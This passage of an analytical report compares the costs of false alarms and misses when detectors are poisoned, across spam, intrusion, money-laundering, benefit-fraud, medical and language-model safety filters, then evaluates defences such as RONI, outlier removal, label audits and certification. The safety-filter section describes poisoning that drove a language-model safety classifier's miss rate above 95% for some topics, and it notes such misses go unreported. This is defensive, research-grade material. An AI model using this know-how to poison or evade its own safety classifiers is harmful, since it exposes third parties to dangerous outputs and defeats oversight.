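Losing two messages out of 2,412 is an FPR of 0.08%. At a weight of 1, a filter with that FPR removes most of the cost of spam, but at a weight of 999 it is more than four times as bad as no filter. The last version did well only because it lost no messages, which happened with one particular number of word features. Androutsopoulos and colleagues concluded that the filter was not safe enough to use if it deleted what it blocked. *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* found that, on personal email at a weight of 999, Naive Bayes filters were roughly seven to nine times as bad as no filter, and a list of keyword patterns was 25 times as bad.

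Spam made up 16.6% of the mailing-list collection, well below even the 50% threshold. A percentage point of FPR therefore costs five times as much as a point of FNR when both errors have equal weight, and about 5,000 times as much when a false positive has 999 times the weight. Poisoning that raises the FPR does more harm here than poisoning that raises the FNR by the same amount.

A high threshold gives a spam filter some protection against poisoning that makes it flag legitimate mail. When label errors are spread evenly, a filter with a 99.9% threshold would flag everything only if 99.9% of legitimate mail were labeled spam, but it would stop blocking anything once just 0.1% of spam was labeled "not spam". The dictionary attacks on SpamBayes got around this protection because they needed no false labels.

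### Malware and intrusion detection

A missed intrusion can give an attacker control of a whole network, or it can do no harm. The harm from false alarms varies almost as much. Antivirus programs often act on their own classifications, as when Microsoft's quarantined harmless printer software. A single false alarm then disables the flagged program on every computer that has both. An FPR calculated over files counts a false alarm on a hobbyist's tool the same as one on part of an operating system.

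In network monitoring, false alarms mainly take up analysts' time and, as at the bank, can crowd out real alerts. Suppose the million daily records in Axelsson's example form 100,000 events, the detector catches both of the day's intrusions, and the only security officer needs 15 minutes to check an alarm. The officer can check 32 alarms in an eight-hour day. At an FPR of one in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms and two real ones, so if they are in no useful order, the officer will find on average only 31% of the intrusions.

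If poisoning raises the FPR by only a tenth of a percentage point, to two in 1,000, the detector still flags every intrusion, but there are about 202 alarms and the officer finds 16% of the intrusions.

Axelsson expects the base-rate problem to grow, because faster computers produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. Physical security has a similar weakness. He cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an electronic alarm during normal working hours, when staff are used to hearing it go off for no reason.

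An operator in this position has to set the threshold partly by how many alarms the staff can handle. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It studies "waiting-time" policies as a compromise.

Whether poisoning does more harm by raising the FPR or the FNR depends on how much a breach would cost. With two intrusions in 100,000 events, a one-point rise in the FPR costs more than a one-point rise in the FNR unless a missed intrusion costs as much as 50,000 false alarms. If each false alarm takes 15 minutes of the officer's time, at a cost of 12.50 euros, 50,000 of them cost 625,000 euros. A breach that shuts down a hospital or a factory could easily cost more, but many intrusions would cost far less. For an antivirus company, false alarms on widely used software may be the greater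 danger because they affect all its customers at once.

Experiments have covered both directions for malware detectors. For network anomaly detectors, the PCA experiments tested only attacks meant to cause missed detections.

### Money-laundering alerts

Banks watch customers' transactions for signs of money laundering and report suspicious ones to the authorities. Whether a reported transaction involved laundering often stays unknown, which makes both error rates hard to measure. But the penalties are clear, and banks face them only for failing to report laundering.

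*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) lists US fines of $25 million for Riggs Bank and $50 million for AmSouth for failing to file suspicious activity reports. Regulators do not fine a bank for reporting an honest customer. Such a report mostly burdens the investigators who have to read it and the customer, who in one case was Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate.

Takáts shows how these incentives can make reports worthless. In his model, the bank sees an imperfect signal of whether a transfer is laundering, and the authorities see only whether the bank filed a report. Suppose 1% of transfers are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time for both laundering and legitimate transfers. A transfer with a suspicious signal then has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, and one with a reassuring signal has a 0.11% chance.

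If a report costs the bank 50 dollars to file, its best threshold is

t = 50 / expected fine,

where the expected fine is the fine for an unreported case times the chance that the authorities discover it. This is the same rule as handling cost divided by amount in payment fraud. With an expected fine of less than 600 dollars, the bank reports nothing. Between 600 and about 44,600 dollars, it reports only the transfers with a suspicious signal. Above that, it reports every transfer, and a report then means only a 1% chance of laundering, which the authorities knew already.

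Takáts calls this "crying wolf" and proposes lower fines and a fee for each report, which would make banks pay for diluting the value of everyone else's reports. His model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the authorities would investigate more and be more likely to find unreported cases. Keeping the old fine would then push banks into reporting too much.

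He found the US record consistent with the model. Fines and reports rose while prosecutions for money laundering fell, even though estimates of the amount laundered stayed about the same. Evidence from Italy is less discouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections and found that inspected banks filed more reports, and not only low-quality ones.

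The two findings can both be right. In the example, raising the expected fine from 500 to 1,000 dollars helps the authorities because the bank starts reporting its most suspicious transfers, and only much higher fines do harm. Italian banks may have faced fines at the lower end of this range. Regulators have also tried to reduce useless reports without cutting fines. According to *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022), concern about such reports led both the US and Europe to replace fixed reporting rules with a risk-based approach.

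In April 2026, FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury bureau that receives the reports, proposed further changes that would let banks concentrate their resources on higher-risk activity. Treasury officials complained that the current system too often measures success by the volume of policies, procedures and reports, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026). In July, the Federal Reserve published a matching proposal that would direct enforcement at "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated or technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

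In terms of Takáts's model, the FinCEN proposal would lower the expected fine for an isolated miss but would not charge banks for needless reports. K2 Integrity, a consultancy, notes that the proposal leaves the requirements for suspicious activity reports unchanged.

We can only infer how poisoning would affect money-laundering detection. A launderer wants the detector to miss transfers, and could benefit from the same retraining loop as a card thief, because a transfer that nobody reports may enter the training data as honest. False alarms would be easier to cause than missed detections. With an expected fine of $44,600, the bank's threshold is 0.11%, so falsely labeling 0.11% of honest transfers as laundering, spread evenly, would make its detector flag every transfer. The bank could add such labels itself if it trained the detector on its own overcautious reports.

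The bank would lose more from missed detections, because it pays the fines. Investigators might lose more from having many false alarms, which would hide the useful reports.

### Benefit-fraud detection

Taxpayers lose money when a benefits agency misses a fraud, but an honest claimant who is wrongly accused can lose their income. The agency may appear to gain from the false accusation, because a wrongful finding that nobody appeals shows up in its accounts as recovered money.

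From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment insurance agency ran a system called MiDAS that could automatically determine that a claimant had committed fraud. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the state seized wages and tax refunds from people MiDAS wrongly accused, that some of them lost their homes or went bankrupt, and that some still fail credit checks.

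Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the often-quoted error rate of 93%, which comes from an early review of only some of the cases. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final count. The agency reviewed 62,784 cases that claimants had not appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator.

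This is a precision of about 15% for the computer's findings, nearly the same as the 14% in the bank example. A bank can tolerate that if a false alarm means a text message asking the customer to confirm a purchase, but Michigan's alarms carried penalties. The review doesn't give an FPR. Calculating one would require knowing how many honest claimants the system had cleared.

In most of the cases where the agency reversed its finding, claimants had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. These cases are false positives for a fraud detector, but not for an overpayment detector.

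The money the state paid back is a lower limit on the harm. The state refunded 20.8 million dollars, or about 470 dollars for each reversed finding. A later class action added 20 million dollars for roughly 3,000 people, about 6,700 dollars each before legal fees. Many others got nothing from that settlement because the state's Supreme Court had limited the case to people whose money the agency first took on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022).

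These amounts can greatly change the best threshold. Suppose a missed fraud costs the state 5,000 dollars and a wrongful accusation costs the agency 50 dollars in staff time. If the agency counts only these costs, the best threshold is a 1% probability of fraud, and it would accuse people who are almost certainly innocent. Adding 6,700 dollars for the harm to the accused person raises the threshold to 57%.

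In August 2015, Michigan stopped making unemployment fraud findings by computer alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) says trained staff now review every potential fraud case, and the agency waits for the result of an appeal before collecting money. Waiting reduces the harm from each false alarm, even if the detector is no more accurate. Staff review alone may not be enough, since the agency reversed 44% of the findings that had gone to an investigator.

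The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits. A risk-scoring model selected some applications for checks, but strict repayment rules and the officials who applied them also caused much of the harm, so it can't be attributed to the model's errors alone.

Those costs are still the best available figures for how expensive false accusations can become. By the end of 2025, the government had recognised 43,753 victims and spent about 6.9 billion euros on redress, or nearly 158,000 euros per victim, according to its answers in the *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Parents receive at least 30,000 euros, and on average about 40,400 after a full assessment, so most of the spending went on other parts of the redress operation.

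The search for victims also had a high error rate. A quick first test missed 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later accepted, about a third of all recognised victims. Courts have set the recovery agency 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and it missed 14,083 of them.

For benefit fraud, the argument that false alarms are the more harmful result of poisoning is based on these costs, not on experiments. An attack could look like ordinary administrative error. Some of Michigan's false fraud findings arose because employers had reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later discovered that claimants had not earned those wages in the weeks they claimed for. If Michigan had trained a new detector on its old findings without reviewing them, the training data would have included about 44,000 false fraud labels.

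### Medical screening

In medical screening, both errors mainly harm the person being tested. A patient whose cancer the test misses may lose the chance of early treatment, and a healthy patient with a positive result may have a painful, risky biopsy they didn't need. Patients and doctors can therefore weigh one error against the other without putting a price on either.

In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin introduced a way to weigh the two errors against each other. They start from t, the probability of disease at which a patient would just agree to a biopsy. A man who would just accept a biopsy at a 10% risk of serious prostate cancer is willing to have ten men undergo biopsies to find one cancer, so nine needless biopsies are as bad for him as one missed cancer. In general, a missed case is as bad as (1 − t) / t false alarms.

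The exchange rate makes it possible to express a test's value as a single number, its net benefit:

net benefit = base rate × recall − (1 − base rate) × FPR × t / (1 − t).

The first term counts the cancers found, and the second subtracts the needless biopsies, converted into an equivalent number of cancers found. The detector with the highest net benefit also has the lowest expected cost.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, by Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, describes a hypothetical test with a recall of 40% and an FPR of 10%, used on men of whom 10% have serious cancer. Among 100 men, the test finds four cancers and leads to nine needless biopsies. At a threshold of 10%, nine needless biopsies count as much as one cancer found, so the net benefit is 0.03, equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 men with no needless biopsies.

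Now suppose poisoned training data raises the test's recall to 50% and its FPR to 20%. Whether this harms patients depends on the exchange rate:

| Threshold | Needless biopsies as bad as one missed cancer | Net benefit before | Net benefit after | Net benefit of a biopsy for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.035 | 0.041 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | −0.125 |

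Doubling the FPR makes no difference to men with a threshold of 10%, because the extra cancers found make up for the extra biopsies. Men with a threshold of 20% lose nearly three quarters of the test's benefit. Men with a threshold of 5% gain slightly, but they would gain more by skipping the test and having a biopsy.

Reasonable thresholds vary with the disease and with what a positive result leads to. Vickers and colleagues consider anything above 20% unreasonable for a prostate biopsy. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* uses 5% to 30% for a breast-cancer model whose positive results would lead to expert review or a biopsy. A missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless referral at the 5% threshold and 2.3 times as bad at 30%. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*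 gives the same range for diabetes screening. In an example about heart attack patients in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, doctors choose more aggressive treatment at a 2% risk of death within 30 days, which makes a false negative 49 times as bad as a false positive.

Better treatment lowers the risk threshold at which patients should be treated. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth taking only if a patient's risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%. A poisoned model that missed patients at moderate risk would do more harm with the more effective drug, even if its error rates were the same.

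For rare diseases, false alarms quickly outweigh missed cases. If only 0.5% of people had a disease and the threshold was 10%, a one-percentage-point rise in the false positive rate would do 22 times as much harm as the same rise in the false negative rate.

Experiments show that poisoning can damage medical models, but the experiment that attacked logistic regression on a breast-cancer dataset measured accuracy, not patient outcomes, so the effect on net benefit is an inference.

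### Safety filters on language models

Many language models have a separate classifier that screens requests or answers for dangerous content, such as instructions for making a weapon. After a false alarm, the model refuses a harmless request, and the user loses some time and may switch to another product. A miss lets the model answer a harmful request, and if someone acts on the answer, the victims may be people who have never used the model. There is no accepted figure for the harm from either error, and the harm from a miss ranges from embarrassment to mass casualties.

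Developers publish refusal rates. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that filters reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests, and increased refusals in real use by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic for a later version, although the two refusal figures measure slightly different things.

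Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose one request in 100,000 is a dangerous jailbreak attempt. Among a million requests, the 2025 filters would stop about eight attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, and refuse up to 3,800 harmless requests. They would be worth using if one harmful answer was as bad as at least 470 needless refusals. Help with a biological weapon is clearly that bad, but a mildly offensive joke is not, so a developer has good reason to set different thresholds for different kinds of content.

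Which kind of poisoning does more harm varies in the same way. The *Rapid Poison* experiments pushed either the false positive rate or the false negative rate of a safety classifier above 95% on some kinds of request. If a filter refused 95% of ordinary requests, users would complain within hours and the developer could withdraw it, but if it missed 95% of requests about one kind of weapon, nobody who benefited would report the problem. Missed detections are therefore the greater danger for the most harmful content. False alarms matter more for everyday topics, where many people would lose a useful service and a missed detection would do little damage.

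### The six settings compared

| Setting | False alarm, and who bears it | Miss, and who bears it | Threshold | More harmful direction of poisoning | Evidence on poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email filtering | Recipient and sender lose a message | Recipient has to delete spam | 50% to 99.9% in experiments | False alarms | Experiments in both directions |
| Malware and intrusion detection | Users lose working software; analysts lose time | Owner may lose control of a network | Depends partly on how many alarms staff can check | False alarms for common software; misses where a breach would be very costly | Experiments in both directions for malware |
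| Money-laundering alerts | Investigators read useless reports; customers come under suspicion | Bank may pay a fine; the public suffers the crime | Very low if fines are high | Misses for the bank; possibly false alarms for investigators | Inference |
| Benefit-fraud detection | Accused person loses income, sometimes a home | Taxpayers lose money | 1% on the agency's costs, 57% with harm to the accused (example) | False alarms | Inference |
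| Medical screening | Patient has needless tests or treatment | Patient's illness goes untreated | About 2% to 30% | Depends on the patient's threshold and the base rate | Experiments on accuracy only; harm to patients inferred |
| Safety filters on language models | User doesn't get a harmless answer | Other people may suffer serious harm | No standard value; should vary with the content | Misses for the most dangerous content; false alarms for everyday topics | Experiments in both directions; relative harm inferred |

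## Detecting and correcting a shift in errors

A bank that suspects poisoning has to measure both error rates before it can correct them, but the records it would normally use may have the same wrong labels as its training data.

### Wrong labels in the test data

Suppose again that 1% of honest payments carry fraud labels, this time in the test data as well as the training data. The attack lowers the bank's true FNR from 42% to 38%. But in a test set of a million payments, 19,900 now have a fraud label: 10,000 real frauds and 9,900 honest payments. The detector lets through about 3,750 of the frauds and, rightly, about 9,440 of the mislabelled honest payments. The measured FNR is therefore

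(3,750 + 9,440) / 19,900 = 66%.

The bank's measured FNR jumps from 42% to 66% even though its true FNR has fallen, and the obvious response is to lower the threshold. To get the measured FNR back to 42%, the bank would have to flag 25% of honest payments. It would then miss only 9% of frauds but raise about 246,000 false alarms instead of 36,000. Its errors would cost 1.3 million euros, which is more than twice as much as before the attack and more than it would lose with no detector.

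The measured FPR would still be correct, at 4.6%, because the payments that still have an honest label really are honest.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, separates a model's true error from its "disagreement rate" with labels that may be wrong. Random label flips do not change the expected ranking of models by overall error if they affect both classes at the same rate and that rate is below one half. The bank could then still tell which of two detectors makes fewer total errors, but it could not determine either one's FNR.

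*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) shows that an operator can run into the same problem when it sets its threshold to meet a target FNR. One of the paper's examples uses the same two normal curves as the bank example. The target FNR is 5%, and 15% of the records labelled harmful are really harmless. A threshold that meets the target on these labels has a true FNR of only 0.6%, but its FPR is 70%, compared with 36% if the same target were met on correct labels.

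Missing fraud labels can make the measured FNR too low instead. Suppose the bank confirms all 5,800 frauds that its detector flags, but customers report only half of the 4,200 that it misses. The measured FNR is then 2,100 out of 7,900, or 27%, while the true FNR is 42%.

The bank can avoid this by checking a random sample of the payments it let through, without waiting for complaints. In a sample of 10,000, it would find about 44 frauds, enough to estimate the FNR with a standard error of about four percentage points. Estimating the FNR is much harder when fraud is rarer. At the EEA's card fraud rate, 10,000 payments would contain only one or two frauds even before the detector removed any.

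### How many confirmed frauds a comparison needs

Even with correct labels, a bank may have too few confirmed frauds to notice a change. Suppose its FNR has long been 10% and an attack raises it to 15%. The standard error of a measured rate p from n cases is

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

With 50 confirmed frauds and a false negative rate of 10% before the attack, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points, so the five-point rise is only about 1.2 standard errors. The bank would expect to miss five frauds without the attack and seven or eight with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 200 confirmed frauds, the standard error is 2.1 points and the rise is about 2.4 standard errors, which would usually justify an investigation.

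The bank would need a sample of about 315 frauds to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the conventional 5% significance level. At the EEA's card fraud rate, that many occur in about two million payments. It would need a larger sample if it was also unsure of the old rate. If it compared 200 frauds from before the attack with 200 from after it, the rise would be only about 1.5 standard errors.

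A change in the FPR shows up much sooner because honest payments are so common. In the main example, a rise from 3.6% to 3.7% would be more than five standard errors in a million payments. The bank can also watch the share of payments it flags, which requires no labels. Hiding half the frauds lowers this share from 4.1% to 1.9%. A fall in fraud or a change in customers' habits could also lower it, so a drop is a reason to check the labels, not proof of an attack.

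Delay makes the FNR even harder to track. A chargeback typically takes nearly a month, so a bank that retrains every week may have replaced a model several times before it knows what the model missed. The most recent FNR figures are also too low, because analysts can confirm a flagged fraud quickly, while a missed one is counted only after a customer reports it. If customers have reported only a quarter of the missed frauds in the main example, the measured FNR is 15%. To compare two models fairly, the bank has to give customers the same amount of time to report the frauds each model missed. Paladini and colleagues warn that an attacker can poison a detector so slowly that a clear drop in performance takes a long time to appear, while the thefts continue.

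Their attack also harmed only the chosen victims, which is a reason to measure errors by group. In the gift-card example, the overall FNR rises from 42% to 48%. In a sample of 200 frauds, that rise is 1.7 standard errors, so the bank could easily dismiss it. But about 12 of the 200 would be gift-card frauds, which the bank used to catch, and it would see that it had missed all 12. Checking many groups does produce false warnings. If the bank tested 50 groups at the 5% level, it would expect two or three to look suspicious by chance.

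### Resetting the threshold on a trusted set

Moving the threshold corrects the shift caused by evenly spread label errors, because these errors leave the ROC curve unchanged. To find the right threshold, the bank needs a trusted set of records whose labels it has checked in a way the attacker cannot influence. Checking them against customers' complaints or the old model's predictions doesn't meet this requirement.

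The trusted set can consist entirely of honest payments, which are much easier to collect than frauds. If the bank moves the threshold until the FPR is back to 3.6%, the FNR also returns to 42%. With 2,000 randomly chosen honest payments, the bank would usually get the threshold within about 0.1 of the right value. An error of that size costs the bank only about 4,000 euros per million payments.

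Adjusting the threshold doesn't work for concentrated poisoning. After the gift-card attack, the bank could lower its threshold until the FPR was back at 3.6%, but the FNR would fall only from 48% to 46%. The bank would still miss all the gift-card frauds and would block more honest payments of other kinds. It therefore needs some frauds with trusted labels as well, to check whether both rates have returned to normal. If only one has, the bank must repair the training data or the model.

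### Rejecting records that worsen accuracy

Barreno and colleagues tested Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), a method for removing poisoned messages before SpamBayes learns from them. RONI trains a small filter with and without the new message and tests both versions on messages whose labels are known. It repeats this on several samples, then rejects the message if its effect on the share of either spam or legitimate mail classified correctly is more than three standard deviations worse than the typical effect of an ordinary message.

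RONI rejected every dictionary-attack message, because a message full of common words damages the classification of many others. It was much less effective against attacks that target a single message, because their effects seldom show up in the test messages. It removed 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed all of them. In the second case, RONI raised the share of target messages delivered from 0% to 21%, but the filter still sent 66% to spam.

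The defence changes both error rates even when there is no attack. It rejected about 3% of ordinary messages, and afterwards the filter correctly delivered 95% of legitimate mail instead of 97% and caught 87% of spam instead of 80%. If spam and legitimate mail arrive in equal amounts, the filter catches seven more spam messages for every two more legitimate ones that it misfiles or marks "unsure". The change is worthwhile only if misfiling a legitimate message or marking it "unsure" is less than about 3.5 times as bad as failing to catch a spam message. Many users would consider it worse than that, at least when the message ends up in the spam folder, but most of the affected legitimate messages were only marked "unsure".

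RONI could also increase missed detections when spammers change their methods. Barreno and colleagues warn that it may reject correctly labelled examples of a new kind of spam because they don't resemble the old kind. Their unoptimised version of RONI also made training roughly a hundred times slower.

A bank would have to adapt RONI, which used 100 test messages at a time. A random sample of 100 payments would contain about one fraud, far too few to show whether a new record increases missed detections. The bank would need test sets with many more frauds and every type of payment that an attacker might target.

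### Removing outliers

Another common defence removes training records that look unusual. Koh and colleagues tested five such filters, including ones that measure a record's distance from the centre of its class or from its nearest neighbours. The operator chooses what share of each class to discard, such as the most unusual 5%.

Poisoned records can look normal. Koh and colleagues' attack on a spam filter succeeded despite data filtering because they placed the poisoned records close together, so that each had near neighbours, and chose positions that the other filters would also accept. The filters stopped the older attacks they tried, which weren't designed to evade such defences. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 survey, similarly concludes that most defences applied during training remain largely ineffective against poison that looks statistically normal.

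The filter also discards genuine records. If the bank removed 5% of each class, it would lose 500 of its 10,000 frauds and 49,500 honest payments. The discarded frauds would be those least like the others, and could include every example of a rare or new method. The retrained detector would probably miss that method, even without poisoning. Losing the most unusual honest payments could cause more false alarms for customers with unusual habits. Koh and colleagues measured only overall error, so their results don't show how large either effect is.

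Outlier removal did not help consistently in the Milan study by Paladini and colleagues. They tried two versions against attackers with limited knowledge, and the change in average thefts ranged from a 32% fall to a 46% rise. They attributed these swings mostly to which customers the attacker happened to choose. The frauds imitated the victims' normal payments, so they weren't outliers.

### Training on simulated frauds

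Paladini and colleagues' own defence adds correctly labelled examples instead of removing suspicious ones. It takes random honest transfers and changes details that a thief could not easily copy, such as the recipient's account and the internet connection, but keeps the amount and the time. It then runs these simulated frauds through the detector and adds any that the detector misses to the training data, labelled as fraud. The bank then retrains the model on this data.

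According to the study's introduction, the defence reduced thefts by 32% to 96% when the attacker had limited knowledge, and sometimes stopped them completely. In the detailed results, however, thefts fell by 13% to 100% in 35 of the 36 combinations of detector, strategy and level of knowledge, and the attacker stole nothing in five of those. In the remaining combination, a cautious attack on the active learning system, thefts rose by 32%, so the 32% in the introduction is an increase. Against an attacker with full knowledge, the defence reduced thefts by 18% to 84%.

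False positives rose by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. These increases are relative, so a false positive rate of 5% would become 5.7% at the low end and 9.2% at the high end. The defence mostly preserved the detectors' ability to catch ordinary frauds, although recall fell for the SVM and the active learning system.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a false alarm costs. The test period had about 168,000 honest transfers. For the greedy attacker with no knowledge of the detector, the table shows how expensive a false alarm would have to be to cancel out the reduction in thefts. Each range covers increases from 83% to 13% because the study does not state the exact increase for each detector.

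| Detector | Stolen without the defence (euros) | Stolen with it (euros) | Break-even cost of a false alarm (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 349,876 | 30,637 | 52–324 |
| XGBoost | 264,530 | 0 | 38–234 |
| Logistic regression | 238,913 | 36,243 | 30–185 |
| Neural network | 273,443 | 151,071 | 19–118 |
| Random forest | 65,107 | 4,330 | 6–37 |
| Active learning | 62,549 | 54,517 | 0.60–3.80 |

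If a false alarm costs 5 euros, the defence saves more than it costs during such an attack with every detector except the active learning system. The random forest benefits relatively little because there were fewer thefts to prevent and it already raised many false alarms.

But the bank has to put up with the extra false alarms all the time, and the attack may never come. If q is the chance of such an attack in any two-month period, the defence pays when

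q × thefts prevented > extra false alarms × c_FP.

For the SVM, an 83% increase in false alarms would add about 6,100 every two months, costing 30,500 euros. The defence prevents 319,000 euros of theft per attack, so it pays if the bank expects such an attack at least once every 21 months or so. If false alarms rose by 13%, it would pay with one attack in nearly 11 years. These figures exclude the ordinary frauds that the SVM would newly miss. They are also based on an attack on only thirty customers, and the defence would be more valuable against a larger one.

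The defence works mainly by blocking the thief's first attempts. Paladini and colleagues found that once one fraud had got through, the detectors still struggled to recognise later ones against the same customer. A bank therefore also needs a way to find frauds already labelled "honest" in its data and correct those labels.

### Auditing the labels

A label audit looks for records whose label doesn't fit their features. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) tested several audits on a set of 50,000 small images in which an attacker had changed 3% of the labels and nothing else. The wrong labels gave the classifier a backdoor, which worked 99.7% of the time.

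One audit scores how suspicious a label is by counting how many of the image's 20 most similar images have a different label. Its success depended heavily on the features used to measure similarity. With features from the poisoned classifier, it scored a flipped label as more suspicious than a correct one 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The classifier had learned to fit the wrong labels, so its features placed mislabeled images near others with the same label. With features from a public image model that was not trained on the labels, the figure was 97%.

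Audits also delete good data. In one test, a strong defence called SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class. An audit that compared each image with the average image of each class deleted only 6%, and the retrained classifier was more accurate and harder to attack. On three harder pairs of classes, though, about a quarter of the attack survived this audit. An attacker who knew about the audit could also get past it.

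Dey and Islam advise judging a label audit by the retrained model, because finding more wrong labels did not always make the model safer. A method called Confident Learning separated wrong labels from correct ones better than their audit did on two of the four class pairs, but on one of those two it left 2.6 times as much of the attack in place.

They measured overall accuracy and the success of the attack, not FPR and FNR, and their ten classes were equal in size. The same kind of audit could be disastrous when fraud is rare. Suppose the bank deletes every record whose label differs from those of most similar payments. In the main example, about 90% of genuine frauds have scores at which honest payments are more common, so the audit would delete them despite their correct labels. The retrained detector would miss about 90% of frauds and raise hardly any false alarms. To avoid this, the bank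 would have to compare the share of fraud labels among similar payments with the share it expected there, or send suspicious records to an analyst instead of deleting them.

For images, there are also good public models trained without the labels being audited. A bank could build features without using its fraud labels, but these experiments don't show how well that would work.

### Certified limits on flipped labels

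Tests against known attacks can't rule out a more effective attack. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a result. One way to get a certificate is to split the training records into separate groups, train a model on each and take a majority vote. Each record belongs to only one group, so a flipped label can change at most one vote. If 70 of 101 models vote to flag a payment, 19 flipped labels cannot reverse the decision, because at least 51 votes to flag it would remain.

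This assumes that a single flip is enough to change a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many flips each model can withstand and combine the results. They also found that a single model trained on all the data could have stronger guarantees than a vote. On the same image collection that Dey and Islam used, their method could still certify some correct predictions after 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels, while an earlier voting method could certify none beyond 500. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, which real networks approximate more closely as they get wider.

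In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) instead search for the worst possible attack on an ordinary training run. They write the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. With 100 training records and a simple model, they could prove the worst case within an hour only for fewer than six flips. For six or more, they obtained a valid upper limit on the damage, which may be higher than the true worst case.

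### Whether any guarantee treats the two errors separately

Neither of these 2026 methods gives separate limits for the FPR and the FNR. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report the share of all test cases that are certifiably correct, and Sosnin and colleagues give an upper limit on total test error. Both methods could be adapted to give separate limits. Mohgaonkar and colleagues certify each prediction individually, so a bank could count the results by class. If the detector certifiably catches 40% of the frauds in a trusted test set despite any 100 flips, its FNR on that set cannot exceed 60% after such an attack. Counting honest payments the same way would give a limit on the FPR. Sosnin and colleagues could make their attacker maximise only missed detections or only false alarms.

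Such a limit would have to account for how rare fraud is. The bank's million training records contain 10,000 frauds, so an attacker who can flip 1% of the labels can hide all of them, which makes a useful limit on the FNR impossible. A certificate for 2% of the labels would cover 20,000 flips, twice the number of frauds. Separate flip budgets for frauds and honest payments would be more informative.

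When label errors are evenly spread, a method developed by Yao and colleagues keeps the FNR below a chosen limit with high probability and reduces the FPR compared with ignoring the wrong labels. The operator has to estimate how common wrong labels are. If the estimate is too high, the method corrects too much and the FNR can exceed the limit. Even estimates that are right on average are not safe enough, because some of them will be too high.

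*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (Zhang, Tian and Li, 2026) presents a method that does not need those figures. It estimates the rates of label error from the mislabelled data and can set a separate limit on the error in each class, although the limits hold only approximately with a finite amount of data. The paper also shows why the method needs an extra assumption. Suppose a tenth of the payments labelled fraud look exactly like ordinary honest payments. They could be honest payments with the wrong label or real frauds that imitate honest customers perfectly, and the data alone are not enough to tell which. The method rules out the second explanation by assuming a particular mathematical relationship between the features of the two classes. The bank's two normal curves satisfy this assumption, but payments by a thief who imitates customers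 well might not.

Neither method would guarantee a limit on either error rate after the gift-card or train-ticket attack, because those attacks don't spread label errors evenly. In an example from Diochnos, an attacker with a fairly small poisoning budget can make standard training produce a catastrophically bad model.
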